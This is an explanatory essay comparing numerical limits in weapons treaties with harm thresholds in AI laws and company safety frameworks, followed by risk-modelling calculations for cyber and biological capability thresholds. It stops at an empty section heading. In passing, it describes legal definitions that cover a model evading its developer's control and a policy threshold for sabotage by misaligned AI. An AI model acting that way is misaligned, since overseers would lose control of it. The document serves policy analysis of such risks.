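The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in Dublin in May 2008, contains no failure rate. It defines a cluster munition as one that scatters explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilogrammes each, and bans it. A weapon escapes the definition if it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each of which:

- weighs more than 4 kilogrammes;
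- can detect and engage a single target object;
- has an electronic self-destruction mechanism; and
- has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

Test errors matter much less for the limit of ten submunitions than for a limit on the failure rate. A cluster bomb with 650 bomblets leaves between six and seven duds on average if 1 per cent fail, but 65 if the true rate is 10 per cent. A shell with nine submunitions can't leave more than nine, even if every one fails. The minimum weight makes it hard to meet the other conditions with a cheap bomblet. Neither number limits how many shells an army fires, which also determines how many duds it leaves behind.

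Germany had suggested the limit on numbers a year earlier, at the 2007 meeting. It proposed munitions with fewer than ten submunitions, each with sensors to find its target, and wanted to call them "alternatives" to distinguish them from other cluster munitions. Germany already had an artillery shell with two such submunitions, and France and Sweden had developed another. An American bomb that releases 40 small sensor-guided warheads exceeds the limit. The features the Europeans chose do reduce the danger to civilians, so self-interest doesn't fully explain their choice. But they could accept the treaty without giving up their newest weapons, and some participants in 2007 worried that poorer countries couldn't afford the replacements.

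### Environmental damage, with and without numbers

Two treaties from the 1970s describe environmental damage in nearly the same words, but only one has agreed definitions for them. The ENMOD convention of 1976 bans hostile use of techniques that manipulate natural processes, such as changing the weather, if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Additional Protocol I, adopted a year later, bans weapons and methods of warfare that are intended or expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the environment. The ENMOD negotiators defined their terms in understandings they sent to the UN General Assembly with the treaty.

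| | ENMOD understandings (1976) | Additional Protocol I (1977) |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Several hundred square kilometres | No agreed figure |
| Duration | Months, or about a season | No agreed figure |
| Severity | Serious or significant disruption or harm to people, resources or other assets | No agreed definition |
| Conditions to meet | Any one | All three |

Even ENMOD has figures for only two of its three terms, and "several hundred" square kilometres is loose. Watts also points out that ENMOD joins the terms with "or", while Additional Protocol I uses "and". This difference matters as much as the figures. If an army seeded clouds and flooded 400 square kilometres for six weeks, it would break ENMOD because the effects would be widespread. Additional Protocol I requires the damage to be long-term as well, and the same flood would almost certainly not qualify.

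During negotiations on the protocol, some delegates spoke of damage lasting decades, with 20 or 30 years as a minimum, but the negotiators never put this in the text. Even so, after Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991, the Pentagon told Congress that negotiators had generally understood "long-term" to mean decades, and that it wasn't clear the damage would qualify.

The protocol couldn't borrow the ENMOD figures, because the understandings state that they apply to that convention alone. Governments also had good reason not to want them. The protocol covers damage from any method of warfare, including ordinary bombing and shelling, so a limit of one season and a few hundred square kilometres could have prohibited a large conventional campaign. ENMOD was easier to accept because it covers only deliberate tampering with nature, which few armies had much use for by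 then, and the United States and the Soviet Union had drafted it together. The United States is a party to ENMOD but rejects the view that the protocol's rule is customary law.

### A casualty figure that sent strikes to Washington

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. In July 2003, *The New York Times* reported that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and all had received approval.

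The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. That advantage differs from one target to the next, so 30 expected deaths was not a legal limit. Killing five civilians to destroy one empty lorry could be unlawful, while a strike expected to kill 35 could be lawful if it stopped a much larger attack. American commanders used other figures in later campaigns, which would make no sense if 30 were the legal limit.

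A figure like this is easier to agree on than a legal limit because it only determines who decides. But planners can avoid scrutiny by bringing an estimate down to 29, which is welcome if they choose a smaller bomb or attack at night, and dangerous if they only change their assumptions. Officers may also start to treat anything below the figure as permitted. If the senior official approves every case, as Rumsfeld reportedly did, it is hard to tell whether the extra review changed anything or whether commanders had already dropped the worst proposals.

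### Why states accepted these numbers

States may accept a numerical limit when it covers a narrow class of object, when someone can measure it without waiting for casualties, when their armies give up little by complying, or when the states it will bind negotiate it themselves. The table compares the treaty limits with two failed proposals, the Swiss draft on bullets and the Red Cross's SIrUS criteria.

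| Limit | Narrow class | Measurable without casualties | Low military cost | Negotiated by those bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 grammes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at first | Yes |
| 20/200 vision | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mine signal and lifetime | Yes | Yes | Yes, with delays for some | Yes |
| Submunition weight and number | Fairly | Yes | Mixed | Yes, without some major users |
| ENMOD understandings | Yes | Yes, but only after damage | Yes | Yes |
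| *Swiss bullet draft* | Yes | Yes | No | Never reached that stage |
| *SIrUS criteria* | No | Mostly no | Disputed | No |

Ease of measurement doesn't fully explain which limits states adopted. The energy limit in the Swiss draft could be tested in soap without injuring anyone, but it got almost no support. States did adopt the visual acuity limit, even though applying it requires testing someone who has been blinded. Limiting a rule to a narrow class of objects seems to help, but it isn't enough either, since the Swiss draft covered only small-calibre weapons.

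What armed forces would have to give up explains the limits better, and the laser protocol gives the clearest evidence. At the last preparatory meeting in January 1995, the United States was the only delegation to oppose any protocol. It was also about to manufacture a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people a kilometre away. A Human Rights Watch report and letters from members of Congress then prompted a high-level study at the Pentagon, which announced on 1 September, three weeks before the conference, that it would support a ban. Both its statement and the protocol protected the range-finders and targeting lasers that American forces relied on. According to Doswald-Beck, the army received orders to stop the rifle-laser programme in the same week that the negotiators finished.

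Giving up the weapon was easy partly because campaigners had made it embarrassing to keep. The ICRC had worked on this for years, starting with four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. So states sometimes give up weapons they once wanted. In another case, Britain went to the Dublin talks on cluster munitions hoping to keep its M85 shells, but gave them up before the talks ended. But the United States, Russia and China, which all have large stocks of cluster munitions, have stayed outside the resulting treaty.

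The effect of negotiation by the states concerned is harder to judge, because the limits they agree to are mostly ones that burden them little. Governments that expect a number to hurt them tend to stay away, or to block it where the conference works by consensus. Negotiation did affect which numbers were chosen. Delegates kept a measure of blindness that two specialists had told them was unsuitable, because they wanted something their own officials could check. A panel of doctors would probably have written a better definition, but it couldn't have made the US Army cancel a laser weapon.

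There are too few cases to separate these causes with much confidence, and the burden a limit puts on states can change long after they accept it. Lithuania ratified the cluster munitions treaty in 2011. In March 2025, three years into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it became the first country to leave, saying it might need the weapons to defend itself.

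## What harms do AI laws and company frameworks say must be prevented?

The numbers in weapons treaties mostly described the weapon, such as the weight of a shell. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, in force since January 2026, instead defines "catastrophic risk" by how many people are hurt or how much property is lost. New York has adopted the same definition. The EU's definition has no such numbers, and AI companies mostly describe the capabilities a model would need to cause harm.

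### More than 50 people or $1 billion

The enacted text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will "materially contribute" to either of two harms. One is death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

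- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

For cyberattacks, the condition about human oversight probably matters more than either number. Suppose a criminal gang has a model write its attack code, directs each step itself and does $5 billion in damage. That attack falls outside the definition unless the model also escaped someone's control. If the gang had used the model to make a nerve agent, its expert-level help would have been enough to meet the definition. A cyberattack is harder to classify if the gang picks the target and leaves the model to work over a weekend, because the law doesn't specify how much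 supervision is "meaningful".

Deaths and serious injuries count equally, so a chemical release that killed 3 people and seriously injured 60 would be over the limit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), quotes the full definition, but its opening summary mentions only deaths. The law's list of definitions doesn't include "serious injury".

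The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up slowly. If an AI agent stole $20 million from each of 100 companies over a year, using a different method each time, the total would be $2 billion, but each theft would be far below the limit. If it stole the same amount from all 100 in one weekend through a flaw in software they shared, a prosecutor could reasonably call that one incident.

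According to the committee, a fall in share value doesn't count as damage to property. If a breach cost a company $200 million to repair and its market value fell by $3 billion, only the $200 million could count. It is less clear whether the income a factory loses while its computers are down is a loss of "property", although such interruptions account for a large part of the cost of cyberattacks.

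The law sets a harm threshold but no risk threshold, because it gives no number for likelihood. One developer could treat a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 as material, and another could ignore anything below 1 in 1,000. "Materially contribute" is equally open to interpretation. A model that supplied one of the ten steps in an attack might have contributed materially if that step was the one the attackers couldn't manage themselves, and hardly at all if they could have looked it up.

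The law addresses that last case by excluding risks from information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a public source "other than a foundation model", meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same information as its model's answer, but not a rival's chatbot. This prevents developers from adding last year's models to the baseline and treating each new release as harmless. However, the exclusion applies only to information, so it doesn't provide a baseline for attacks that a model carries out itself.

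The threshold of 50 victims helps define the risks that developers must plan for, but the threshold for reporting some incidents is much lower. Developers must report a loss of control over a frontier model, or a theft of its weights, if it results in a single death or bodily injury.

### New York's change from 100 to 50

New York's RAISE Act originally covered "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act uses "catastrophic risk" and California's figures. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

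The amendment also changed the required causal link. The original bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. That test is harder to meet than California's. Suppose a developer knows that one user in a million will try to build a weapon with its model, and that the model would help a great deal. The developer can foresee the harm, and its contribution would be material, but it is hard to call the harm a probable consequence of releasing the model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the two states now use the same definition.

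New York may end up with a more precise definition. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes a new office in the state's financial regulator that can issue rules to implement the act. Those rules could explain what counts as a material risk, though the definition doesn't require them to.

### Why 50?

Neither the findings in SB 53 nor the committee's discussion of which harms to cover explains why the thresholds are 50 people and $1 billion. An earlier bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the number of people at more than 100. Lowering the number to 50 widened the definition, while most other amendments at the time narrowed the bill.

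The missing explanation is awkward because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 partly because it wasn't based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. That bill referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number and set a damage threshold of $500 million. Its successor gives a number for casualties and sets a higher damage threshold, but there is no published calculation for either.

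Newsom's expert working group had advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The committee justified the list of conduct by arguing that each item would once have required expert knowledge. This is a good argument for including biological weapons and sophisticated cyberattacks, but a weak one for assault or extortion, which people have always committed without training. The committee also mentioned a better reason for including those crimes, which is that a model might commit them with little or no human prompting.

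If California's law treats harm to 50 people as equal to a $1 billion loss, each person counts for $20 million. In 2024, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.7 million for use in writing its rules. The $20 million figure is in the same range if all the victims die, but it is very high for an injury that someone survives. There is no sign that legislators made this calculation.

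Once one law had the figures, others could copy them, as New York's change shows. In October 2026, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) described a confidential draft, obtained by Politico, in which the AI developer Anthropic proposed the same two figures for a federal law. Shared figures simplify compliance for companies operating in several states, but the texts' agreement isn't independent evidence that 50 is the right number.

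California won't necessarily revisit its harm figures either. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but that review doesn't cover the harm figures.

### The EU's systemic risk

The EU AI Act (2024) defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market because of a model's reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale. The definition doesn't specify a number of victims, a sum of money or a period over which to count them.

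The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers much more than California's. A model that manipulated voters across several countries might pose a systemic risk without injuring anyone. But the act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under a literal reading, a capability could stop being high-impact once better models appeared, even if it was as dangerous as before.

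The EU's voluntary code of practice (2025) makes the term more specific. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its description of cyber offence includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, so it covers the gang that directs its own attack, which California's law does not. The code sets no number for "significantly". Under the code, each developer defines its own measurable levels of risk, based at least partly on what its models can do.

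### What the companies count as severe

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, lists twelve developers with published policies. OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is unusual in putting numbers on harm. It covers "severe harm", which a footnote defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework doesn't derive either figure. If "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the definition equates each death or grave injury with $100 million in damage, five times as much as in California.

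OpenAI uses the definition mainly to choose which abilities to watch. It tracks an area if, among other conditions, a model could plausibly cause severe harm there that wasn't possible with older tools, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open new pathways. Because these thresholds describe what a model can do, testers don't have to estimate how many people would die.

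Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, uses a much larger scale. It reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company explicitly declines to use a statutory definition and addresses SB 53 in a separate document. For novel chemical and biological weapons, its benchmark is an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, nearly 300,000 times the minimum number of victims needed to meet California's threshold.

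The policy's more precise figures describe the people a model would help. The threshold for novel weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model reaches it if the team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of a small number ("e.g., hundreds") of world-leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the date prevents the baseline from rising with each release, and California achieves the same by excluding other AI models from its baseline. OpenAI also uses a fixed date in biology, where it asks whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. None of these texts has a number for "meaningful".

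These thresholds can classify the same event differently. The NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in 2017 and did more than $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate. If an AI model caused similar losses on its own, they would be well over California's limit if most of the losses counted as property damage. They would be at least ten times too small to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and would be hard to see as a fundamental destabilization of global systems.

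### Three approaches to cyberattacks

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity describes an ability, without specifying who would use it or what damage would follow. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) announced that the company's model Astra had reached the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems, without a human directing the individual steps. OpenAI classified Astra under its existing framework, although Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

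Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0, September 2025) focuses on the harm a model would add. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it gives attackers enough extra help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The framework doesn't put a number on "severe scale", so an outsider can't check whether a given forecast exceeds the threshold.

The difference matters when several models have the same skill. Suppose a new model can break into well-protected systems unaided, but last month a rival released an equally good model that anybody can download. The new model still meets OpenAI's threshold. Under Google's wording, a developer could argue that it adds little harm, since attackers already have the rival's model. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) made that argument even easier, because its most serious category covered models that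 would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

Added harm is the better test for a cheap model with ordinary skills. Suppose a model can't find unknown software flaws but makes routine fraud and ransomware so easy that 10,000 criminals each do an extra $1 million in damage a year. The $10 billion total might be severe enough to count under Google's framework. The model wouldn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, though it might meet the lower High threshold, which covers removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It would probably fall outside SB 53, because people direct the attacks and each incident is small.

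A capability is easier to test than a harm. Researchers can give a model a set of well-protected systems and see whether it breaks in, much as an inspector in 1899 could saw a bullet in half. To apply Google's wording, they also have to forecast how many attackers will use the model, what other tools those attackers have and how quickly defenders will use the same capability to fix their software. A capability threshold, like the rule on bullets, can describe the object accurately but fail to capture the harm it causes.

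Anthropic's main policy no longer has a cyber category. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) listed cyber operations among the abilities that needed investigation, but the company hadn't settled on a threshold or safeguards for them. The 2026 version has four thresholds, covering known and novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. Its changelog describes the February rewrite as comprehensive but doesn't explain the omission of cyber operations.

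However, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* names cyber risk as one of four kinds of catastrophic risk that the law should address, and the separate framework that the company wrote to comply with SB 53 covers cyber offence. These documents may differ from Anthropic's best-known safety policy because of scale, since an attack can do more than $1 billion in damage without threatening global systems. A reader who looked only at that policy would get the wrong idea of which dangers the company assesses.

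The table compares the main texts, using their cyber wording where they have it.

| Text | Harm counted | Number | Time frame | Causal link | Baseline | Outcome or capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and New York from 2027 | Death, serious injury, property loss | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Single incident | "Materially contribute" | Public sources other than AI models, for information only | Outcome, from listed conduct |
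| EU AI Act | Harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | None | None | Specific to high-impact capabilities | Most advanced models | Outcome |
| EU code of practice | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks | None | None | Enabling attacks | Existing barriers, undated | Outcome, then capability levels |
| OpenAI | Death, grave injury, economic damage | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | Immediate or irremediable | Pathway to severe harm | None for Critical cyber; 2021 tools for novices in biology | Capability |
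| Google DeepMind | Expected harm at "severe scale" | None | None | Sufficient uplift | Undated | Added outcome |
| Anthropic (novel weapons) | Events like COVID-19 | None for victims | None | Replaces scarce experts | AI models of 2023 | Capability, with an outcome as yardstick |

The harm numbers in the first column of figures affect cyber safeguards less than their prominence suggests. Raising California's limit from 50 people back to 100 would change the legal status of few imaginable cyberattacks, but deleting the condition about human oversight would make the law cover most of the serious attacks that criminals carry out with AI help. The negotiators of the laser protocol similarly found that the word "specifically" mattered more than the figure for eyesight.

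The laws and the company policies have also influenced each other. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. OpenAI (2026) has since published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit those laws. The framework's definition of systemic risk includes "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", which combines California's words about likelihood with OpenAI's term for the damage. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The legislature chose the figure of 50 people but left each company to work out which capabilities would endanger that many.

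## How is a limit on harm converted into a limit on what a model can do?

A developer that wants to avoid contributing to a billion-dollar disaster has to work out which model abilities would make one likely. The quickest way is to imagine the disaster and name what the attacker lacks. For example, in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment primer, Holden Karnofsky starts from the worry that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. His capability threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have "a substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Testers can design experiments around this description, but it doesn't show how much risk remains just below the threshold, or why the chance has to be substantial. Other researchers have tried to calculate capability limits from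 limits on harm.

### Risk estimates as a guide

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that a company first set a risk threshold, such as a cap on how much its model may raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage. The company then uses this threshold to help choose its capability thresholds, and relies mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model.

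The risk threshold comes first because it limits the risk of harm, which is what people care about. Two abilities can sound equally alarming even if one would endanger a hundred times as many people as the other. A company that judged them by how alarming they sound could spend its safety budget on the less dangerous one.

But estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for a company to base a release decision directly on them. Suppose a company's limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per year, and its experts' estimates for a finished model range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Managers who want to release the model can cite an expert whose estimate is below the limit. They would find it harder to dismiss a capability threshold that the company published a year earlier, because an outsider can repeat the test.

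Setting the threshold early doesn't improve the estimate behind it, though. If the experts were wrong by a factor of ten, the capability threshold is in the wrong place too. Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds a more direct role if the estimates became more reliable.

Some companies have barely started on the first step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers on whether they define the risk they will tolerate. One developer got 3 per cent because it named outcomes to avoid but not how much risk of them it would accept. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes figures for deaths and damage but not for likelihood.

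*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for making the estimates. The analyst describes concrete scenarios, breaks each into steps, and estimates the harm that would occur without language models. The analyst then chooses test scores that indicate the relevant ability, estimates how much a model with those scores would add, and totals the results.

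### A calculation for cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, applied this procedure to the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, hoping to find a common minimum. Their formula for each type of attack is:

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × average harm per success

They compare this figure with and without AI for each type of attack and add up the differences. They then multiply the total by a number that depends on how the model is released, which is 1 for a public interface, lower for restricted access and higher for open weights.

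Anterola and colleagues use Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, as a worked example. They assume that without AI there would be 80 million phishing attempts a year, of which 10 per cent would succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. They also assume that public access to the model would lead to 16 million more attempts, a fifth of the original number, and that 12 per cent of these would succeed. The added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. There is no baseline to subtract from this figure, because the extra attempts would not have happened without the model.

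The full calculation covers ten types of attack, which fall into three groups.

| Attackers | Example | Yearly harm without AI | Added with public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled criminals | Phishing, email fraud | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Organised groups | Ransomware against large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Elite and state-level groups | Attacks on critical infrastructure | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
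| Total | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

As a benchmark, the paper borrows $1 billion from California's definition of catastrophic risk. To keep the added harm below that, the developer would have to cut the model's exposure to 1/67.9, or about 1.5 per cent, of what it would be with public access. The estimates for the different release conditions are:

| Release condition | Multiplier | Added yearly harm |
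|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public interface with stronger safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | Near 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The multipliers for filtered and vetted access depend on the attacker. A petty criminal would rarely pass an identity check, but a government's hackers could pass one by posing as a legitimate company.

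### How far the answer moves

Anterola and colleagues say that almost all of these inputs are their own estimates. The main exception is the $500 billion total, which comes from a 2026 study of global cybercrime by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti and has a 90 per cent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divided this total among the ten types of attack, so doubling it would double every dollar figure that follows.

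The next table changes one assumption at a time. The rows for FBI losses and existing criminals extend the paper's calculation using its other inputs.

| Assumption | Added yearly harm with public access | Exposure allowed under a $1 billion limit |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| Baseline of $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| Baseline of $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.74% |
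| Baseline of $16.6 billion, the losses reported to the FBI in 2024 | $2.3 billion | 44% |
| Better defences cancel 75% of the harm added by less skilled criminals | $30.7 billion | 3.3% |
| Model never completes the simulated attack used to measure its skill | $49.9 billion | 2.0% |
| Existing criminals also reach the higher success rates | $164 billion | 0.6% |

Public access exceeds $1 billion on every row, even with the FBI figure, which excludes crimes that victims did not report to it. Anterola and colleagues strongly defend only this conclusion. The restriction a developer would need is much less certain. An access programme that left 5 per cent of the public exposure would meet the limit on two of the seven rows.

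The favourable result for vetted customers is just as fragile. It depends on the assumption that vetting and monitoring leave organised criminal groups with 0.9 per cent of the exposure they would have through a public interface, and nobody has measured that figure. If the figure were 5 per cent, the added harm would be about $1.05 billion, and vetted access would fail too.

The central estimate counts only new attempts, which makes the model look safer. The last row drops this assumption, because the criminals behind existing attempts can use the model too. If those criminals, apart from the elite groups, reached the success rates assumed for new attempts, the added harm would more than double. The central estimate also leaves out defenders who use the model to find and fix weaknesses, which makes the model look more dangerous.

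Adding up the ten types also treats them as separate, although a stolen password is often the first step in a ransomware attack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks for this kind of problem. In these diagrams, the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, so an analyst can trace the effect of a better phishing email through to the ransom payment without counting the harm twice.

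In the table, a model that never completes the simulated attack would still add almost $50 billion a year in harm, about fifty times the limit, because most of the estimated harm comes from ordinary fraud. On the paper's figures, an increase of just over 1 per cent in phishing attempts would be enough to reach the $1 billion limit. This result is the biggest problem for deriving a capability threshold, because a limit this low can't separate a dangerous model from any popular chatbot that writes convincing emails.

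Anterola and colleagues propose a capability threshold for cyberattacks, but they don't derive it from the limit on harm or the dollar figures. A model would trigger stronger safeguards once it completed the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. They justify this threshold by pointing out that no model had reached it before 2026, and say it would stand even if their harm estimates changed. The threshold may still be sensible. The harm calculation is more useful for showing how effective access controls would need to be.

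### A year's total and a single incident

California's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a total for the year. Most of that total comes from small crimes. The extra phishing attempts succeed 1.92 million times, with an average loss of $10,000, and none of these would count under the law. The cybercrime total also includes what companies spend on security, which isn't damage to property. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference.

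The paper's inputs can also be used to estimate how often an attack would do more than $1 billion of damage, which is closer to the question in the law. Two of the ten types of attack, disruption of critical infrastructure and national-scale compromise, do more than $1 billion of damage on average. The estimates imply about 0.0026 extra successful attacks a year for these two types together, or one every 380 years. Attacks through a software supplier average $500 million of damage, with 0.35 extra successes a year. If one in ten of those did more than $1 billion of damage, the combined rate would be about one every 27 years. The answer therefore depends heavily on how much the damage varies around its average, and the paper uses only the average.

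*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes an output better suited to this purpose, which is the probability that harm exceeds a given amount within a given time. An expected total doesn't determine this probability, because a guaranteed loss of $1 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion have the same expected value.

Total yearly harm is still worth limiting, because two million extra frauds are a serious harm even if none is a catastrophe. But a yearly limit needs its own justification, and it has to be high enough that someone could detect a breach. An extra $1 billion would be hard to detect, because it is 0.2 per cent of the assumed baseline and the uncertainty about that baseline spans $900 billion.

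### Why biology has no number

Criminals attack computers millions of times a year, so a bad estimate of phishing will eventually conflict with the records. There are no comparable records for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues put the modern rate of successful sophisticated attacks at effectively zero. Experts can estimate the usual number of attempts, the chance that a whole attack succeeds and the deaths that would follow, but nobody has observed any of these, so there are no outcomes to check the estimates against. The Red Cross surgeons, by contrast, could check their limits against thousands of casualty records.

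A model's effect on an attacker's chance of success is also harder to determine. An attacker has to get through several stages, from planning and obtaining materials to production and delivery, and the chance of completing them all is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of planning an attack correctly and, after that, a 1 per cent chance of carrying it out, which gives an overall chance of 0.5 per cent. A model that made the planning certain to succeed would only double the overall chance, to 1 per cent. If the model instead raised the chance of carrying out the attack from 1 to 5 per cent, the overall chance would increase fivefold, to 2.5 per cent. Language models so far help most with information, and most tests measure that kind of help. There are few agreed tests for the practical stages.

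Multiplying the probabilities of the stages can make an attack look less likely than it is. If an attacker can get past one stage in three independent ways, each with a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, but an analyst who counts only one way would enter 10 per cent. Laboratory automation and biological design software may also make the practical stages easier, so an estimate that is reasonable now could soon be too low.

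Anterola and colleagues therefore only describe what a threshold might look like once experts have supplied estimates for every stage. In one version, a model would cross the threshold if it at least doubled the chance of a successful attack in about a tenth of computer simulations, and the gain came from the practical stages.

But doubling is a poor measure of added harm. Koessler and colleagues want limits on the absolute increase in risk, and point out that 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5 per cent more from shark attacks. Doubling a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 adds ten thousand times as much risk as doubling a chance of 1 in 10 million. An analyst can use a ratio without knowing the starting chance, but whether a doubling matters depends on that chance.

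### Compared with which world?

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a baseline, and its size depends on what the baseline includes. Suppose people attempting a harmful task succeed 1 time in 1,000 with textbooks alone, 2 times with internet search, 5 times with last year's AI models and 6 times with a new one. The new model adds 5 successes per 1,000 attempts compared with textbooks, 4 compared with internet search and 1 compared with last year's models.

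*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews companies' policies and finds that they don't always specify which comparison they use. Koessler and colleagues add that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include a company's own earlier models or only its competitors' models. The $500 billion in the cyber calculation is also ambiguous. The paper treats it as the harm without AI, but it is a 2026 estimate and may include crimes that AI had already made easier.

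The ordinary weapons in the Red Cross baseline changed slowly. Armies had used the Kalashnikov for about half a century. But a baseline of released AI models can change several times a year. In the invented series below, the yearly chance of a severe attack starts at 1 per cent, and each new model raises it by a fifth. Under the rule, no release may add more than 0.5 percentage points.

| Latest model | Yearly chance of a severe attack | Added since the previous model | Added since the world without AI |
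|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | | |
| A | 1.20% | 0.20 points | 0.20 points |
| B | 1.44% | 0.24 points | 0.44 points |
| C | 1.73% | 0.29 points | 0.73 points |
| D | 2.07% | 0.35 points | 1.07 points |
| E | 2.49% | 0.41 points | 1.49 points |

Every model passes when compared with its predecessor, even though the risk ends up two and a half times as high as it began. Model C fails if the comparison is with the world without AI. If the rule instead limited the relative increase to 25 per cent per release, no model in the series would fail, and after ten releases the yearly chance would be 6.2 per cent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth if developers use existing models as the baseline.

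A fixed baseline prevents this drift within one company, but it doesn't cap the total either. If three companies each release a model that adds 0.4 percentage points to the 1 per cent baseline, all three pass. The total might rise by only 0.4 points if attackers treat the models as interchangeable, but it could rise by 1.2 if each model helps different people, and no single company's assessment would show which had happened.

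### The case for and against marginal-risk clauses

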